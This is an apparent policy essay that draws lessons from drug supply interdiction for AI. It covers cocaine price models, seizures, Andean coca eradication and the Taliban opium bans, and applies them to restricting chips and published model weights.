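# Lessons from drug supply interdiction for restricting the spread of AI model weights

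## How interdiction is meant to work, and what could be restricted in AI

Supply interdiction targets the production, transport or sale of a banned good rather than the demand for it. In drug policy, it includes eradicating crops in source countries, seizing drugs at sea and at borders, controlling the chemicals used to make synthetic drugs, and arresting sellers. Most drug-control money goes to this kind of enforcement. *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (Caulkins and Reuter, 2010) estimates that the United States spent about $40 billion a year on drug control in the late 2000s, roughly three-quarters of it on enforcement.

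Some governments are trying or considering something similar with artificial intelligence (AI). Building the most capable AI models takes large numbers of specialized chips. A finished model is a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone with a copy, the right software and enough chips can run. A government worried about misuse, such as a model helping a novice make a weapon, can try to withhold the chips or the weights. It then has to ask whether the capability will become scarce or arrive by another route, a question drug economists have worked on for forty years.

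### Price, availability and quality

Interdiction can reduce drug use by making a drug more expensive, harder to find or lower in quality. Economists have studied price most. The effect of a price rise depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases change when the price changes by 1 percent. If buyers cut back sharply, both use and sellers' revenue fall. If dependent users keep buying most of what they bought before, use falls a little and sellers take in more money. Caulkins and Reuter call this elasticity perhaps the most important number in judging supply control, because overdoses rise and fall with consumption, while theft by users who need cash and the corruption of officials rise and fall with spending. A price rise can therefore reduce overdoses and increase theft.

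A drug can also run out, so that a buyer with money finds no seller. Caulkins and Reuter use two oil shocks to show how this differs from a price rise. In July 2008 oil reached $147 a barrel, but drivers could still fill their tanks if they paid the high price. During the 1973 embargo some drivers could not buy gasoline at all. Drug markets under pressure nearly always resemble the 2008 case, with drugs still available at a higher price. Even when a drug has not run out, though, buyers spend more time and effort in a market with few sellers, because buyers and sellers struggle to find each other.

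Dealers short of stock often dilute the drug instead of raising the price of a bag, so researchers use the purity-adjusted price, which is the price per pure gram. If a gram of powder costs $100 and half of it is cocaine, the purity-adjusted price is $200. If purity drops to 25 percent, the purity-adjusted price doubles to $400, though the buyer still pays $100 for a gram of powder. Dilution also puts users at risk. Aziani (2026) notes in *On Reuter's Contribution to Drug Policy Debate* that heroin purity can swing widely within one city over a short period, and that neither traffickers nor users can reliably tell how pure a batch is. A user accustomed to weak heroin takes more of it, and may die when a strong batch arrives.

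### Risks and prices

*Risks and Prices* (Reuter and Kleiman, 1986) gives the standard account of how enforcement raises drug prices. Selling drugs takes little capital or skill, so people keep entering the trade until it pays about as well as the other work open to them, allowing for the danger. Sellers therefore pass any costs added by enforcement on to buyers, much as they would a tax.

Part of that cost is lost goods. If police consistently seize a third of all shipments, traffickers send 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram they mean to deliver, and the price covers the extra half kilogram. Aziani describes such seizures as a "stochastic tax", a random loss that traffickers plan for and that does not cap the amount they can deliver. Seizures can also increase drug production, because traffickers need enough to cover what police will seize.

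The other part is payment for personal risk. Dealers want compensation for the chance of prison, as miners and deep-sea divers do for dangerous work, and they spread it over what they sell:

risk payment per unit = (chance of punishment × money value of the punishment) ÷ units sold

Suppose, for illustration, that a dealer faces a 50 percent chance of a prison term and would agree to serve it for $500,000. The dealer would then need 0.5 × $500,000, or $250,000, to accept the risk. A dealer who sells 10,000 grams while running that risk must add $25 to the price of each gram, while one who sells 100,000 grams needs to add only $2.50.

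The division at the end of the formula explains much about real drug prices. Reuter (1994), in *The organization and measurement of the international drug trade*, considers a pilot who demands $500,000 to fly 250 kilograms of cocaine. The fee adds $2,000 per kilogram, less than 2 percent of the retail price. Each quarter-gram sale exposes a street dealer to about a 1 in 3,000 risk of prison and a 1 in 70,000 risk of being killed. Reuter judged $10 a reasonable mark-up for these risks, or $40,000 per kilogram.

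The model also does fairly well against dealers' earnings. Caulkins and MacCoun (2003), in *Limited Rationality and the Limits of Supply Reduction*, go through an earlier estimate for regular street dealers in Washington, DC, in the 1980s, who made about $27,000 a year after paying for their stock. From that they subtract:

- $2,100 for a 7 percent risk of serious injury, which the estimate values at $30,000
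- $10,500 for a 1.4 percent risk of death, at $7,500 for each percentage point
- $8,910 for a 22 percent risk of prison, with 18 months served and each year valued at $27,000 in lost earnings

About $5,500 remains, or $6.65 an hour. Dealers in the study who also had legal jobs earned a median of about $7 an hour at those jobs, a surprisingly close match for data this rough. For the cocaine trade as a whole in 1990, Caulkins and Reuter attribute 24 percent of the retail price to compensation for the risk of prison, 33 percent to compensation for the risk of violence, and 1 percent to the wholesale price in Colombia. The violence figure may well be lower in calmer years, since the crack markets were near their peak in 1990.

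The model is weak on how a cost imposed early in the chain affects the street price, which matters for deciding where to intervene. Suppose heroin costs $50,000 a kilogram at the border and $500,000 on the street, and better border control raises the border price to $75,000. If wholesalers pass on only the extra $25,000, the street price rises by 5 percent. If their other costs grow in proportion to the value of what they handle, for example because more valuable stock attracts more theft, the street price rises by 50 percent. Caulkins and Reuter treat the question as open. Cocaine prices in the 1980s fitted the proportional version, but prices were falling at every level then, perhaps for some common reason.

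The other weak point is the assumption that dealers weigh their risks carefully. Caulkins and MacCoun point out that people don't commit to selling drugs for a year. A beginner buys a batch, divides it and sells it within a week or less. In their example, the chance of getting through one such cycle without arrest or death is above 99 percent, while the chance of getting through a year of sixty cycles is about 64 percent. Someone who would refuse the risk of a year may accept the risk of one cycle, and then of another. The market also doesn't remove dealers who misjudge the risk, since they still make money even if they earn too little to justify the danger. Caulkins and MacCoun could not measure how much this weakens deterrence. They argue only that modest departures from careful calculation could be enough to break the link between enforcement and price.

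### Prohibition and added enforcement

Banning a product and enforcing the ban more toughly are separate policies, and the evidence for them is very different. A courier company will carry a kilogram of legal goods from Bogotá to Miami for under $50. Caulkins and Reuter put the gap between cocaine's export price and its price in Miami at about $13,500 a kilogram. Much of that kind of cost appears as soon as a government enforces a ban at all, and doubling the number of police does not double it. Dealers cannot advertise, take a supplier to court or work from fixed premises. They package by hand, though a machine would do it for a fraction of the cost, because a machine would be hard to move before a police raid.

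Researchers disagree about how much prohibition raises drug prices. *The Effect of Drug Prohibition on Drug Prices* compares the mark-up from farm to retail for cocaine and heroin with the mark-up for legal goods. It concludes that the two drugs cost substantially more than they would in a legal market, but that the difference is smaller than earlier research had suggested.

There is much less evidence that added enforcement raises prices. *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?* (Pollack and Reuter, 2014) reviewed the available studies and found little evidence that a higher risk of arrest, prison or seizure raises prices even at the level of the trade it targets, let alone on the street. American cocaine prices fell during decades of rising imprisonment. There are few studies, and most concern markets that were already large.

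That last point could be important, because there are reasons to expect interdiction to work better against small markets. Dealers charge for the risk they take, which depends on the amount of enforcement per kilogram sold. If a market grows tenfold while enforcement grows fivefold, the risk per kilogram halves, an effect that Kleiman named "enforcement swamping". Buyers and sellers in a small market also have trouble finding each other, so even a few arrests have a large effect. Most formal models of drug epidemics have a tipping point at perhaps a tenth or a fifth of the eventual level of use, after which use tends to climb the rest of the way on its own. Caulkins and Reuter could think of very few countries that had pushed a mass market back down. Their clearest example is Communist China's suppression of opium in the 1950s, which relied on coercion that no democracy would accept.

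Early enforcement may have stopped LSD, ketamine or PCP from becoming mass drugs, or they might never have become that popular anyway. Pollack and Reuter acknowledge that researchers cannot study a market that did not form. The case for acting early is a sensible deduction, but very little data supports it.

### Displacement and substitution

When supply control disappoints, it is often because suppliers or users have adapted. Displacement, or the "balloon effect", occurs when production or trade shifts to another place, route or producer. Substitution occurs when users switch to a different product because their usual one has become scarce or expensive. One policy can cause both. Caulkins and MacCoun cite Kleiman's suggestion that tougher action against marijuana in the 1980s encouraged smugglers, dealers and users to move into cocaine, which is easier to hide.

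Displacement and substitution show up differently in the data. After displacement, enforcement may appear to have succeeded on the original trafficking route while users elsewhere pay the same price as before. After substitution, the targeted drug can actually become rare and expensive, so anyone who tracks only that drug will record a success, even if users have moved to something more dangerous. In AI, displacement would include a shipment of restricted chips that reaches its buyer through a third country. A user who cannot get one model and downloads another that does the same job would be substituting. A government that wants to keep a capability scarce has to worry about both, since it gains little from making one particular model unavailable.

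### What there is to restrict in AI

Current AI models are networks of simple units joined by connections, each with a strength, or weight. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes how developers set the weights. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network huge amounts of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then refines the model with further examples and with rewards for good answers. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Using the finished model, called inference, also takes chips, and it takes more of them when the model reasons at length before answering.

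The developer then decides who gets the weights. With a closed model, the developer keeps them and sells access through a website or a programming interface. With an open-weight model, anyone may download them. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, lists the consequences of publishing weights. Other people can modify the model, and can train away its safeguards with far less money and skill than it took to build. The developer cannot take the weights back or see what people do with them. Users can run the model on their own or rented machines without sending the developer any data. They can also keep copying a downloaded file, whereas a gram of heroin is used up when someone takes it.

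A government could step in at four points.

**Chips.** Limits on the sale or export of advanced chips make a model harder to train and, once it exists, harder to run for many users. Chips are physical goods made in factories, so of the four targets they are the most like drug shipments or precursors (the chemicals needed to make synthetic drugs).

**Theft and leaks.** The weights of a closed model are stored on the developer's computers, and a government can require the developer to guard them or help it do so. Bengio and colleagues report research suggesting that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Some security improvements could come quickly, but others, such as secure hardware supply chains, would probably take years. As of December 2025, no theft of a model's weights had been publicly confirmed, though intruders had broken into other systems at leading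 AI companies.

**Publication.** A government could forbid the release of certain weights, require a license before release, or allow the public to use a model only on the developer's servers. It could also allow only vetted researchers to have the weights.

**Use of published copies.** Once the weights are out, a government can punish particular uses or order hosting sites to remove the weights. Removal is difficult when there is no central host to receive the order. The French company Mistral AI, for example, released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system without a central host. NTIA expects legal takedowns to have more effect on very large or heavily used models, because these are more likely to depend on commercial data centers. It also says the best place to act may be further downstream, such as restricting the physical materials needed to build a weapon with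 a model's help.

Even if a model's weights are guarded, other developers can still gain capabilities from it through distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one.

NTIA's advice on timing is much the same as the drug economists'. A capability that has appeared in one open-weight model may be impossible to remove from circulation, so restrictions work best before that happens. NTIA calls the time between a capability's appearance in closed models and its appearance in open ones the "policymaking runway". In its 2024 report, NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good. It also acknowledged that proof of danger might come only after someone had built or released the dangerous model, so governments that want to act early have to rely on forecasts.

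### Questions for each case

The same questions apply to a heroin drought and to a ban on chip exports:

1. What did the government target, and at which stage of supply?
2. What happened to the price, adjusted for quality, and to availability?
3. How long did the effect last?
4. Where did supply or demand go?
5. What harm did the control itself do?

Official totals are often a poor guide to the answers. Seizures can rise because policing has improved or because more drugs are in transit. Production estimates may be worse. Reuter recounts how the US State Department's estimate of Mexican marijuana production went from 5,700 tons in 1988 to 47,000 tons in 1989 because its estimators had changed their method. He calculates that Americans could have smoked that much only if 35 million of them were very heavy users, about ten times any reasonable estimate. Prices are better evidence where researchers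 have them, because a real shortage is hard to hide from buyers.

The question about harm should cover several kinds of harm, including those caused by the controls themselves. Aziani separates the damage that drugs do to health, the damage that illegal markets do through violence and corruption, and the damage that control does through imprisonment and unequal policing, and stresses that no common unit exists for adding them up. For controls on AI, the harm includes the loss of lawful uses. NTIA's list of the benefits of open weights is a fair starting point: researchers with small budgets can study and adapt models, hospitals and banks can use them without sending out private data, and a handful of large developers have less control over the market.

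## Cocaine: falling prices under rising enforcement

Cocaine has long been a main target of American supply interdiction, but it still got cheaper. Caulkins and Reuter think it plausible that a US cocaine seller's risk of prison was more than five times higher in 2005 than in 1985. Over the same period, the purity-adjusted price fell by about three quarters.

Under the risks-and-prices model, prices should have risen, because dealers who face more prison should charge more. Enforcement swamping may explain the early 1980s, when cocaine sales perhaps grew faster than the number of sellers behind bars. It can't explain the later years, because the estimated number of chronic users (people who used cocaine on at least eight days a month) fell by about a third between 1988 and 2000, while drug imprisonment kept climbing. These estimates are shaky, and revisions changed the figures for single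 years a good deal, but they consistently show that the market did not grow.

Falling demand and falling violence may account for some of the slow price decline after 1990. The people in the trade were getting older and probably less violent, so dealers may have charged less for physical danger. Patients under 30 made up 40 percent of cocaine treatment admissions in 1992 and 26 percent in 2006. But most of the price fall came in the 1980s, while consumption was still growing. Caulkins and Reuter attribute that earlier fall to a trade that was still taking shape. Smugglers moved their main point of entry from Miami to the Mexican border, and full-time dealers on street corners took over from people who supplied friends in nightclubs. A larger and more experienced trade probably had lower costs, and those savings could have exceeded the costs that enforcement added.

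### Whether enforcement slowed the fall

Cocaine prices might have fallen even further without the extra enforcement. Kuziemko and Levitt (2004), in *An empirical analysis of imprisoning drug offenders*, tested this by comparing states. The number of people in American prisons mainly for drug crimes rose from about 24,000 in 1980 to nearly 400,000 in 2000, but enforcement increased more in some states than in others. Kuziemko and Levitt used the prices that undercover federal agents had paid for cocaine to estimate an average price per pure gram for each state and year, then checked whether the price rose in states where police made more drug arrests per resident or where a larger share of arrests ended in prison. The calculation removes lasting differences between states and anything that affected the whole country in a given year, so it can detect an upward effect of enforcement on prices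 even while prices fall everywhere.

They estimated that increases in drug arrests and imprisonment between 1985 and 1996 had a modest effect, leaving cocaine 5 to 15 percent more expensive than it would otherwise have been. If the price would otherwise have fallen from $100 to $22, a 15 percent increase would have left it at $25. Drug arrests rose from 460 to 600 per 100,000 residents, which they associated with a price rise of 6 to 11 percent. The share of drug arrests ending in prison more than doubled, from 2.6 to 6.1 percent, but its estimated effect on price ranged from a 1 percent fall to a 4 percent rise and was never statistically significant. Nearly all of the estimated effect comes from arrests, which is odd because the biggest change in American policy was in imprisonment.

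The true figure could be higher or lower. A local jump in demand for cocaine raises the price and also gives police more dealers to arrest, so the estimate would attribute to enforcement a price rise that buyers caused. If police make more arrests because a city has more cheap cocaine, the estimate would understate the effect of enforcement. The price data are also poor. Undercover purchases aren't a random sample of sales, and Kuziemko and Levitt had to discard the highest and lowest 5 percent of prices each year because the full data gave nonsensical results. Even on their own estimate, they thought it unlikely that the rise in drug imprisonment had been worth its cost.

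Ten years later Pollack and Reuter reviewed the available studies and were more sceptical. They found little support for the claim that tougher enforcement raises prices, and a modest amount of weak evidence against it. They thought every study had serious problems, and the studies are hard to compare because they measure enforcement and prices in so many ways. In a comment on the review, *Yet Another Dimension of the Ineffectiveness of Supply-Side Interventions*, Mejía (2014) adds that governments rarely change enforcement for reasons unconnected with the drug market, so researchers struggle to separate the effects of enforcement from changes already under way in the market.

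An effect of 5 to 15 percent could easily go undetected in data this poor, and Pollack and Reuter don't claim that enforcement is useless. Their argument is more about who bears the burden of proof. Governments spend billions and lock up hundreds of thousands of people partly because they believe this raises drug prices. Because evidence for that belief is lacking, Pollack and Reuter think some wealthy countries should probably spend less on enforcement, especially the kinds that do the most social damage.

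### Prices from farm to street

Another problem with overseas enforcement is that cocaine is very cheap where farmers grow the coca. Caulkins and Reuter give the following prices per kilogram, adjusted to pure cocaine. The last column divides each price by the retail price.

| Stage | Price per pure kilogram | Share of retail price |
|---|---|---|
| Farm gate, Colombia | $800 | 0.7% |
| Export, Colombia | $2,400 | 2% |
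| Wholesale by the kilogram, Los Angeles | $19,000 | 16% |
| Wholesale by the ounce, Los Angeles | $27,000 | 22% |
| Retail, United States | $122,000 | 100% |

Suppose eradication made cocaine five times as expensive at export. The export price would rise by $9,600 a kilogram, and if traffickers passed on exactly that amount, the street price would rise by 8 percent. The street price would rise much more if costs after export grew in proportion to the drug's value.

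At the farm end, though, the evidence favors the small effect of farm prices on retail prices. Coca leaf prices in Peru have swung sharply with little or no visible effect on the price of crack in Los Angeles. American cocaine prices also move more closely with American heroin prices than with European cocaine prices. If events in the Andes set street prices, American and European cocaine prices should rise and fall together. Dealers' risks and costs in the country of sale seem to matter more.

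### Replacing seized cocaine

Seizures run into much the same arithmetic. Traffickers who lose a load lose what they paid to buy and move it, which is far less than its value on the street. If police seize a share *s* of what traffickers ship, and a kilogram costs *c* at the point of loss, then:

extra cost per kilogram delivered = *c* × *s* ÷ (1 − *s*)

Take a group that wants to deliver 1,000 kilograms and pays the export price of $2,400. If police seize a third, the group has to ship 1,500 kilograms. The 500 lost kilograms cost $1.2 million, or $1,200 for each kilogram that gets through. Higher seizure rates, again chosen only for illustration, give these results:

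| Share seized | Shipped to deliver 1,000 kg | Extra cost per kg delivered | Share of retail price |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 1,500 kg | $1,200 | 1% |
| One-half | 2,000 kg | $2,400 | 2% |
| Four-fifths | 5,000 kg | $9,600 | 8% |

The figures leave out the cost of boats and crews and the risk of prison. They also assume that Andean producers can supply the extra cocaine at the old price, which is doubtful in the last row, where they would have to make five times as much as users consume. Even so, Aziani credits calculations like these with helping to move drug-control money away from interdiction.

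A seizure costs traffickers more the later it comes in the supply chain. Replacing a kilogram in Los Angeles costs $19,000, about eight times as much as replacing one at export and 24 times the price at the farm gate. This favors intercepting finished cocaine over destroying crops, at least before counting what the government spends to remove a kilogram by each method. But once the drug is past the border, dealers split it into smaller and smaller lots, so police have to find many more lots to seize the same amount.

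Police seize a large share of the world's cocaine. Kuziemko and Levitt cite official figures for 1996 of about 700 tons produced worldwide and more than 200 tons seized. For 2022, the *Colombia Executive summary 2023* from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) puts world production at 2,757 tons of pure cocaine and seizures at 2,026 tons. Dividing seizures by production would overstate the share seized, because the weight of the seizures includes whatever traffickers had mixed in. Even with these seizures, users have far more cocaine than before. UNODC's *Global cocaine market* estimates that the amount left after seizures could have quadrupled between 2015 and 2024. In several regions seizures have grown even faster than the world total, which UNODC treats as a sign that more cocaine is reaching those regions.

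The market also replaces dealers whom police arrest. Caulkins and Reuter estimate that an American metropolitan area of a million people has about 3,300 retail cocaine sellers. In a large crackdown, police arrest a few hundred of them, and those who remain can sell more. People who leave prison with little chance of a legal job often return to dealing, which maintains the supply of replacements.

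Interdiction has nonetheless produced some shortages. In 1989 and 1990, American efforts against traffickers coincided with a war between the Colombian government and Medellín traffickers. The US price of cocaine rose by 50 to 100 percent at its peak, the increase lasted about 18 months, and hospital data suggest that overdoses fell for a time. Cocaine-related problems, which had grown during the 1980s, stopped growing at about the same time, although nobody can tell whether the shortage was the cause.

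Caulkins and Reuter think a shock like this requires removing a large part of the trafficking capacity at once, or a method that most traffickers rely on. They also think most shocks have owed a lot to luck. A city that hires more police officers can count on more arrests, but no government knows how much it would have to spend to cause a shortage. Prices usually return to their old level within a year or two as traffickers adapt.

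### Coca growing in the Andes

In the early 1990s Peru and Bolivia grew most of the world's coca, and small planes carried Peruvian coca paste to Colombia for refining. The Peruvian air force, with American help, then began to intercept the planes. Coca production fell in Peru from the middle of the decade and in Bolivia from the late 1990s. But Colombian farmers planted enough to make up the difference, so coca growing across the region did not begin to decline until 2002.

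Attention then moved to Colombia, where planes sprayed coca fields with the weedkiller glyphosate under Plan Colombia, a program that the United States backed from 2000. According to Mejía, growers responded by coating the leaves with molasses to keep the herbicide out and by improving their planting methods to get more from the remaining land. Coca growing declined for some years after 2002, but American cocaine prices kept falling until at least 2007, as one would expect if the farm price of coca barely affects the street price of cocaine.

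Colombia banned aerial spraying in 2015 after reports linking glyphosate to cancer. Ana María Rueda, an analyst at Colombia's Ideas for Peace Foundation, told The Latin Times that the end of spraying was a key factor in the surge that followed. It can't be the only factor, because the increase had already begun. According to UNODC's *Colombia potential cocaine production increased by 53 per cent in 2023*, estimates of the country's potential cocaine output rose every year for ten years after 2013.

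The most recent world figures are the highest yet. UNODC's *Trends in coca cultivation and cocaine manufacture* reports 385,100 hectares of coca in 2024, almost three times the area in 2014. Cocaine manufacture reached about 4,100 tons (range 3,800 to 4,700), more than four times the 2014 level. Each hectare therefore yielded at least a third more cocaine than in 2014, an increase that a government would miss if it judged eradication by area alone. Growth in the planted area slowed from 35 percent in 2021 to 2 percent in 2024, so the area may be near a plateau.

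These output figures are somewhat uncertain because, as UNODC acknowledges, some of the data for converting coca into cocaine date from 2003 to 2005. The direction of change is much less doubtful, since wholesale prices have recently fallen in several transit countries.

In Peru, large-scale eradication now reduces the total area of coca only slightly. Official figures in The Brussels Times' *Peru* show that the government eradicated 26,475 hectares in 2024, the most in eight years. The total area fell by only 3,029 hectares, to 89,755, because farmers replanted, often in more remote places. Given the difference between these figures, growers must have planted roughly 23,000 hectares to replace what they lost.

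After three decades of enforcement, coca growing has moved around within the Andes but mostly stayed there. Most of it is still in Colombia, Peru and Bolivia, according to UNODC's *Illicit crop cultivation*. Ten of Colombia's 1,122 municipalities contain half of the country's 261,000 hectares of coca, according to *Boletin de Noticias del ODEI Junio 2026* (2026), a bulletin from the Colombian peace research institute Indepaz.

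Cocaine production is concentrated in a few places, but it isn't a chokepoint because large numbers of farmers and small processing labs can make up for lost output. Caulkins and Reuter think the trade is narrowest where smugglers export the drug and carry it through transit countries, but they doubt that even this stage is a true bottleneck, since plenty of capable people could replace the smugglers.

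Trafficking routes also shift. At the launch of the 2026 *World Drug Report*, Chloé Carpentier, who led work on the report, said that cocaine bound for western and central Europe has been moving from the large North Sea ports to smaller ones, where there may be less interdiction (United Nations, 2026).

### Violence and imprisonment

Mejía points to growing evidence that tougher enforcement in drug markets causes more violence. The work he cites includes *Scarcity without Leviathan* (2020), his study with Castillo and Restrepo of cocaine seizures and violence in Mexico. The usual explanation is that a shortage increases traffickers' total revenue if users keep buying, and traffickers fight over the money.

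As Mejía notes, this is hard to reconcile with Pollack and Reuter's review. If enforcement doesn't raise prices, it can't raise revenue in this way. Prices may rise too briefly to appear in the data, since most price reports are annual and most shortages last less than a year. Enforcement could also cause violence without affecting prices. Kuziemko and Levitt note that when police remove a trafficker who controls an area, rivals are likely to fight over it.

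Felbab-Brown (2014) argues in *Calibrating Law Enforcement and Its Purpose* that eradication often intensifies insurgencies, binds local people more closely to the insurgents and leads to more human rights violations, without bankrupting the armed groups that live off drugs. She allows for exceptions, such as pushing growers out of national parks, but that exception would cover little of Colombia's coca. Indepaz reports that 4 percent of it grows in national parks, compared with 21 percent on the lands of Black communities and 12 percent in Indigenous reserves.

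The greatest harm from drug enforcement in the United States has been imprisonment, which falls disproportionately on poor minority communities. Caulkins and Reuter proposed cutting the number of drug prisoners from about 500,000 to 250,000. They expected the cut to have only modest effects on drug prices and use, and pointed out that enforcement would still be tougher than it ever was under the Reagan administration.

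### Preventing a mass market

Nearly all of this evidence comes from a market that was already large. Caulkins and Reuter argue that enforcement can more easily prevent a mass market from forming than shrink an existing one. Part of their reasoning is that each dealer runs a higher risk when there are few dealers.

Another part of the explanation is the capacity to supply. High-level trafficking takes know-how that people mostly acquire by working with an existing trafficker. When a drug is new, the number of people able to supply it may therefore grow more slowly than the number who want it. Suppose the number of users doubles every six months and trafficking capacity doubles every year. After two years there are sixteen times as many users but only four times as much capacity. At some point the lack of traffickers limits how fast use can spread, and arresting one removes capacity that others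 can't quickly replace. In a mature market, most dealers could handle more of the drug than they do, so an arrest has little effect on supply.

Drug use also spreads through friends and acquaintances, so keeping one person from starting may keep several others from starting later. New and occasional users probably respond more to price than dependent users do, and by around 2000, hard-core users accounted for 84 percent of American spending on cocaine. An early price rise would therefore reduce use by more than the same rise twenty years later.

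Caulkins and Reuter therefore advise governments to work to keep a drug rare while hardly anyone uses it, which is cheap and affects few people. Once use is growing fast, the realistic aim is to delay its spread. In an established market, they would use little more enforcement than it takes to keep dealers out of sight. They add that falling prices in a growing market don't prove that enforcement failed, because prices might have fallen faster without it.

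That is reasonable, but it makes the theory very hard to refute, and Caulkins and Reuter concede that there is almost no good direct evidence for or against it. One of their better examples is methamphetamine, which was popular on the West Coast years before it became common in Missouri. Demand in Missouri was presumably no lower, and legal products usually spread across the country faster than that. Enforcement may have delayed the drug's spread to the state by a decade or more, though nobody can rule out other causes.

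Cocaine itself may now be a better test. Carpentier described new markets in West Africa, previously a transit area, and signs of others in parts of Asia. Europe is a less encouraging example. In 2010 Caulkins and Reuter suggested that delay might be the right aim for cocaine in parts of Europe, and by 2026 Carpentier was reporting wider use there, including more use of crack. Enforcement either slowed the growth or made no difference, and it is impossible to tell from the figures which.

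If AI follows the same pattern as cocaine, controls will achieve most before a capability has many suppliers. After that, seizing a shipment of chips or removing a copy of a model will matter little if someone else can replace it cheaply.

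## Opium and heroin: the Taliban bans and the Australian shortage

Cocaine traffickers have usually replaced what governments took from them. Heroin provides better evidence of what a large cut in supply does, because its supply has collapsed more than once. In 2000–01, the Taliban stopped nearly all opium growing in the areas they held. They did so again from 2022, when Afghanistan was producing about 80 percent of the world's illegal opium. In Australia, heroin became scarce within weeks at the start of 2001.

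### Two bans in Afghanistan

Heroin is made from opium, the dried sap of the poppy. The Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, banned poppy growing in July 2000, a few months before the autumn sowing. UN surveyors found about 82,000 hectares of poppy in 2000 and 7,600 in 2001. Opium output fell from about 3,300 tons to 185, and the farm price rose from roughly $30 a kilogram to $300. Most of the remaining poppy grew in Badakhshan, a northeastern province largely held by the Taliban's opponents. American-backed forces overthrew the Taliban in late 2001, and by 2002 farmers were again growing poppy on about 74,000 hectares.

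Over the next sixteen years the United States spent more than $8 billion on drug control in Afghanistan, yet poppy cultivation reached a record 328,000 hectares in 2017. The Taliban retook power in August 2021, banned poppy again in April 2022 and enforced the ban from the next crop. The figures below come from UNODC's *Afghanistan Opium Survey 2025* (2025). Those for 2026 come from Global Issues' *Afghanistan opium production jumps fivefold as farmers find ways round Taliban ban* (2026) and the Dari-language site Afghan Paper (2026).

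| Harvest | Poppy (hectares) | Opium (tons) | Farmers' income from opium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 232,000 | 6,200 | $1,360 million |
| 2023 | 10,800 | 333 | $113 million |
| 2024 | 12,800 | 433 | $260 million |
| 2025 | 10,200 | 296 | $134 million |
| 2026 | 43,000 | just under 1,500 | about $525 million |

Poppy cultivation in Helmand, the main growing province before the ban, fell from 122,045 hectares to 142 in a single year. The Taliban could warn villages before sowing and punish farmers who planted anyway. American and Afghan government forces had to find and destroy crops already in the ground, often in districts where the Taliban were stronger. A government that controls the territory can stop production where foreign enforcement can't, if it is willing to make its own farmers bear the loss.

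Even the Taliban have struggled to enforce their ban everywhere. In Badakhshan, farmers planted 7,408 hectares of poppy in 2024, up from 4,305 before the ban. When officials came to destroy the crop in 2025, farmers burned tractors and blocked roads, and the Taliban temporarily suspended the operation. UNODC cites reports that about a dozen civilians died in the clashes.

The 2026 harvest was the first large increase since the ban. Farmers hid small plots inside cereal fields and walled compounds, or staggered their planting so inspectors would not find everything at once. According to Afghan Paper, more than 90 percent of poppy fields in Helmand were hidden, and better rain explains part of the larger harvest. The Taliban say they destroyed 22,000 hectares that year. Taliban spokesman Abdul Mateen Qani rejected the UN's findings (Pajhwok Afghan News, *UNODC reports rise in opium poppy cultivation,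 production in Afghanistan*, 2026).

The planted area is still less than a fifth of what it was in 2022, and UNODC thinks it is too early to tell whether the ban is failing. The increase may have started before UNODC's surveys recorded it. Alcis, a company that maps crops from satellite images, found that the area grew from 7,382 hectares in 2024 to 12,818 in 2025, whereas UNODC recorded a fall that year.

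### Why heroin did not run out abroad

Opium keeps for years, and the UN Information Service (2025) put stocks of Afghan opiates at 13,200 tons at the end of 2022, about twice that year's harvest. Traffickers had built up some of this stock because they expected a ban, according to Drink and Drugs News' *Global opioid market at a ‘turning point’, says UNODC*. Traders also had plenty of opium when the first ban began, after a record harvest in 1999.

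A simple formula gives the delay:

years until stocks run out = stock ÷ (yearly use − yearly production)

At the United Nations launch of the 2026 *World Drug Report*, Carpentier said that stocks would last until the end of the year and that she expected a major shortage in 2027. Suppose users of Afghan opiates consume the equivalent of 3,600 tons of opium a year, an illustrative figure chosen to roughly reproduce UNODC's date, and Afghan farmers produce 350 tons. Stocks then shrink by 3,250 tons a year, and 13,200 tons last about four years, until the end of 2026. On the same assumptions, the larger 2026 harvest would delay the depletion of stocks by about four months.

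The date depends on the size of Afghanistan's stocks, which nobody can measure well. Alcis estimated that they were still around 12,000 tons in 2025, according to *Heroin and other opioids* (2026), a report from the European Union's drugs agency (EUDA). If that is right, and use and production stay as assumed above, stocks could last until 2028 or 2029. They would last longer if heroin use has fallen since the ban, because UNODC's calculation assumes that it has not.

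Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported UNODC's finding that the main markets abroad for Afghan opiates had seen no real shortages until early 2024, nearly two years after the ban. Supply then tightened, and in twelve of those markets the price of a pure gram of heroin rose from around $250 in 2023 to almost $500 in 2024, according to KabulNow's *UN* (2026), a summary of that year's *World Drug Report*.

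European dealers seem to have passed much of the shortage on to buyers by diluting their heroin. EUDA reports that the price of brown heroin, unadjusted for purity, was 25 percent lower in 2024 than in 2014, and that purity has fallen markedly over the last four years. National averages for street purity now range from 8 to 33 percent.

The rise in Afghan prices can't explain much of the rise in Europe, since the source price of heroin, like that of cocaine, is a tiny share of the retail price. A kilogram of heroin in Afghanistan cost about $2,200 before the ban and just over $6,000 in early 2024. That adds about $4 a gram, or perhaps $5 to $8 per pure gram, while the European price rose by nearly $250. Either traffickers and dealers charged more because heroin was scarce, or their mark-ups grew in proportion to its cost. Scarcity seems more likely, because Afghan prices had jumped well before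 European ones did.

It's harder to say whether people used less heroin. Treatment admissions for heroin fell in 17 of the 19 countries that reported figures for 2024. But the number of Europeans entering treatment for heroin had been falling for years, and the people who use it are getting older, so some of that decline would have happened without a ban.

### New growers and synthetic drugs

Myanmar overtook Afghanistan as the largest opium producer in 2023. Its farmers planted 53,100 hectares of poppy in 2025, up from 45,200 the year before and the most in ten years (Mishra 2025, *Myanmar*). Displacement caused by the Taliban's ban is probably only part of the explanation, because poppy growing in Myanmar had been rising since 2020, and the UN links it to war and economic collapse. Drink and Drugs News reports that Myanmar's output has more than doubled to over 1,000 tons, but that increase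 replaces only about a tenth of the 5,900 tons that Afghanistan stopped producing. Myanmar is also much farther from Europe, and traffickers would have trouble replacing the established Afghan routes.

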